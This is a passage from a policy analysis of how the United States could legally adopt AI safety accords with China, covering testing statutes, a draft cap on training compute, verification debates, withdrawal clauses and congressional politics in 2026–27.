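
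Congress could pass that statute without voting on an international agreement. The president could then make a political commitment with Xi to keep the two countries' testing rules similar. A later president could drop the commitment on the first day in office but would still have to enforce the statute. Congress similarly legislated a halt to nuclear tests in 1992 without waiting for a treaty.

The two governments would also need a separate set of tests that both could see. The June order provides for a classified benchmark to decide which models need review, because a public one could reveal American cyber capabilities. Asia Society suggests that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest place to start. The US agency responsible for nuclear warheads has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, China's own safety framework lists the same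 dangers, and neither government wants knowledge of these weapons to spread.

### A cap or pause on training

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training for some open models has already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

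The draft would require each government to confine any group of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to monitored facilities. Each government would also have to punish researchers who worked on forbidden methods, give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, and protect whistleblowers even if they had signed secrecy contracts. In the United States, these duties would require changes to criminal, property and contract law. The draft partly provides for this by obliging each country to pass whatever laws it needs to impose the penalties.

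Approval by 67 senators or by majorities in both houses would not prevent constitutional challenges to an AI accord. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no international agreement can override the Bill of Rights. Companies could demand warrants before inspections, and researchers could argue that a ban on publishing algorithms violated their freedom of speech. Courts might still uphold carefully written rules.

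Two other provisions would probably draw objections in the Senate. The draft would have its members agree in advance that measured military or cyber attacks on illegal AI projects are not acts of aggression. It would also let an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, amend the text by consensus. Senators who approved the original text would probably insist on voting on amendments, as they did with the 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty.

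The limits would nevertheless need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run at the draft's lower threshold could match a present run at the upper one in about four years, since the thresholds are a factor of 100 apart and 3⁴ is 81. At the same rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 2.5 in 303 days, the time between New START's signing and its entry into force. These gains are one reason the draft restricts research as well as computing.

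Congress could let an American agency lower the limits as methods improved, but a statute would have to authorize this clearly. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone had made after ratification. An AI company could raise the same objection to a new threshold set by an international council.

R Street doubts that governments could verify such limits. It points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage until Japan left and built freely, and to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated in secret. It argues that AI has nothing as measurable as tonnage, so the country that kept its word would fall behind. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain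 frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

R Street's examples do not all support the same conclusion. Japan left the naval system openly, so better verification would not have kept it in. The biological convention had no inspectors, so it shows the danger of omitting verification but not that verification is impossible. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which governments have some chance of finding and counting. R Street's case is stronger against limits on research, because Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI.

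### The argument over the word "treaty"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, comparing it to the nuclear agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev reached in the 1980s, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Trump left that agreement, the INF Treaty, without a vote in Congress, so making an AI accord a treaty would not necessarily stop a president from leaving it on his own.

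Supporters of a halt to superintelligence disagree about whether to call for a "treaty". Some prefer the word because they want something as serious as the major nuclear accords and as hard to abandon. Others worry that national security officials, who associate it with a two-thirds Senate vote, will dismiss anyone who seems to use it loosely. Scher and colleagues call their draft an "agreement" and leave the American approval process open, but people could take "agreement" to mean that a president can impose the cap alone. Advocates could avoid both problems by saying they want a binding agreement, approved by Congress, with a law to enforce it.

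### Does the statute on arms limits cover AI?

The 1961 statute on arms limits requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts a militarily significant limit on its armed forces or armaments. No court or published government opinion appears to have applied it to AI, so the analysis below relies on its wording.

The statute most clearly covers limits on military hardware. A ban on a type of autonomous weapon or a cap on the number of armed drones would limit armaments in the ordinary sense. A promise to keep a human involved in military decisions is a rule of conduct, like the 1972 naval rules, so it probably falls outside the statute unless the promise is so strict that it makes a weapon useless.

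A cap on commercial training fits the statute's wording less well. A private data center is not part of the armed forces, and a model that writes software or answers medical questions is not normally an armament. The statute refers to limits on forces and armaments, not on every product they might use. This weakens the argument that a cap on private training is covered because the Pentagon buys commercial models and the cap would arguably limit its future strength. That argument is more persuasive for a model whose main value is breaking into computer systems. It is strongest for a cap like the one in the superintelligence draft, which would apply to the government's own training runs as well as to companies'.

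Whether the 1961 statute applies matters more in practice for military accords than for commercial ones. Congress would have to legislate to bind private developers either way. But a president could carry out many limits on military AI by giving orders, so the statute might be the only legal reason to ask Congress first.

Congress can also restrict military AI without an accord. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also create a record of system failures and near misses, which could supply information for an incident channel. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to prohibit AI in nuclear targeting. If Congress enacts the ban, a later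 president who abandoned the political commitment that Biden and Xi made in Lima still could not lawfully let AI make the launch decision.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how limits on training should end and proposes a five-year accord. It would create an organization to work out the conditions under which developers could safely do more. If the governments could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the accord for two more years or let it end. A country could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances.

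| | Planned duration | Notice before early withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Unlimited | 12 months |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years, with a possible 5-year extension | 3 months |

Finke chose four months by imagining a country outside the accord that had just acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI. That might make the accord firmer, but senators have approved arms treaties with withdrawal clauses for decades and would probably demand one.

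An accord's planned duration could influence the choice of legal form. Nixon's officials justified using a joint resolution for the 1972 Interim Agreement partly because the agreement would last five years, and Finke's terms would support the same argument. The draft with no end date looks more like the ABM Treaty, which also had none. If Congress or the Senate approved Finke's extension clause at the start, a president could use it without another vote, as Biden did with New START. New conditions for relaxing the cap would be harder to approve in advance, because nobody could know what the organization would recommend. Congress could ask to see any new conditions and reserve a period to object.

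A longer notice period would give the next president more chance to reverse a withdrawal. With a 12-month period, any notice given after January 20, 2028, would still be pending at the inauguration on January 20, 2029. With a four-month period, the notice would have to come after September 20, 2028, to still be pending then.

Under the draft, a departing country must also remove or disable its large groups of chips under supervision. Otherwise, it could prepare during the notice period and start training when the period ended. But a government that had decided to build dangerous AI would be unlikely to comply because of the legal obligation alone, so the clause would depend on the threat of sanctions or force. The US government would also need a statute to take the chips from their private owners.

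Congress would also have to decide what happens to the American statute after a withdrawal. If the statute remained in force, a president who left the accord would still have to enforce the cap on American companies. That would discourage a hasty exit, but companies would object to obeying limits that China no longer observed. Congress would probably link the cap to Chinese participation, which would give the president back much of the control over whether the cap survives.

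### The Council of Europe convention

The United States has signed one binding agreement on AI but has not ratified it. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 countries that promotes human rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024, and the Biden administration signed that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no American ratification or formal step to leave, and the database's log of changes, which runs to the end of June 2026, records no change to the American entry.

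The European Union ratified the convention on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no other signatory in the database has. It needs five ratifications, three of them from the Council's member countries, so it is not in force. China has not signed it.

The convention would not require much of American companies, because each country can either apply the convention's principles to private developers or deal with those developers by other measures. Even so, neither Biden, who signed it 137 days before leaving office, nor Trump appears to have sent it to the Senate. An AI accord with China signed late in a president's term could stall in the same way, although a successor would find it harder to ignore an accord with the only comparable AI power.

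### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. This helps supporters of stronger accords because Democratic leaders will control the committees and the schedule, so they can hold hearings on a testing law or an AI accord that Republican leaders might not have taken up.

It helps less with the votes. The 17 senators who signed the September letter were 43 short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill and 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty. Many other Democrats would probably join them, but the party will almost certainly need Republicans to reach 67 and probably to reach 60. Obama could not have ratified New START without the 13 Republicans who voted for it.

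Democrats also disagree about China. While Van Hollen's group was asking for an agreement in September, Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The two positions are compatible in principle, but China might demand chips in return for accepting a cap, and many senators would then have to choose between the cap and the chip restrictions. Trump's dealings with Xi divided the Senate over AI, trade and human rights, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

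The president is a bigger obstacle than the new Senate. Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected limits on AI development (Enikos' *Politico*, 2026, a Greek summary of a Politico report). Congress cannot make him negotiate, and he could veto a testing law. Supporters might attach the law to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has used to restrict missile defense tests and to delay a treaty withdrawal. Congress overrode Trump's veto of that act in December 2020, but large majorities in both parties supported the whole defense budget. A disputed rule on commercial AI might reduce that support.

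### A staged route

The draft superintelligence agreement includes a plan to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full cap. Asia Society also expects progress in layers, though toward a more modest result. It foresees one or two years of work on technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow measures against dangers that both governments recognize. In legal terms, a staged route could have these steps:

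1. The president makes a binding executive agreement on the incident channel and on notice of incidents the government knows about.
2. Congress passes a law that requires companies to report serious incidents and test frontier models.
3. If the earlier steps work and both governments want a cap, Congress approves it as a congressional-executive agreement or the Senate approves it as a treaty, with a law to enforce it.

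R Street objects to this progression because it fears that talks will gradually turn into limits. The vote needed at the third step partly addresses that concern, because a president could not lawfully move from a hotline to a cap on companies without Congress.

Supporters of strong limits worry instead that starting with an informal accord makes reversal more likely. The Iran deal is the obvious example, and the AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 are another. Asia Society says those talks did not survive the change of president, mainly because they relied on diplomats and White House staff rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models.

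An executive agreement is a reasonable basis for a first step such as an incident channel, but a poor one for a pause in large training runs. If a president abandoned the channel, the other country would lose a line of communication that the next president could restore within weeks. A pause would be much riskier, because companies that stopped training for a year could not recover the time if the other country had secretly continued. A government that expected to be cheated might refuse to start.

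Congress could also pass the reporting and testing law before the president reaches any agreement with China, which would make a later promise easier to believe. A president could still weaken the law by neglecting it. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models while they carried out the new executive order. A law that required the tests, set a deadline for publishing the results and gave CAISI its own funding would make that harder to do quietly.
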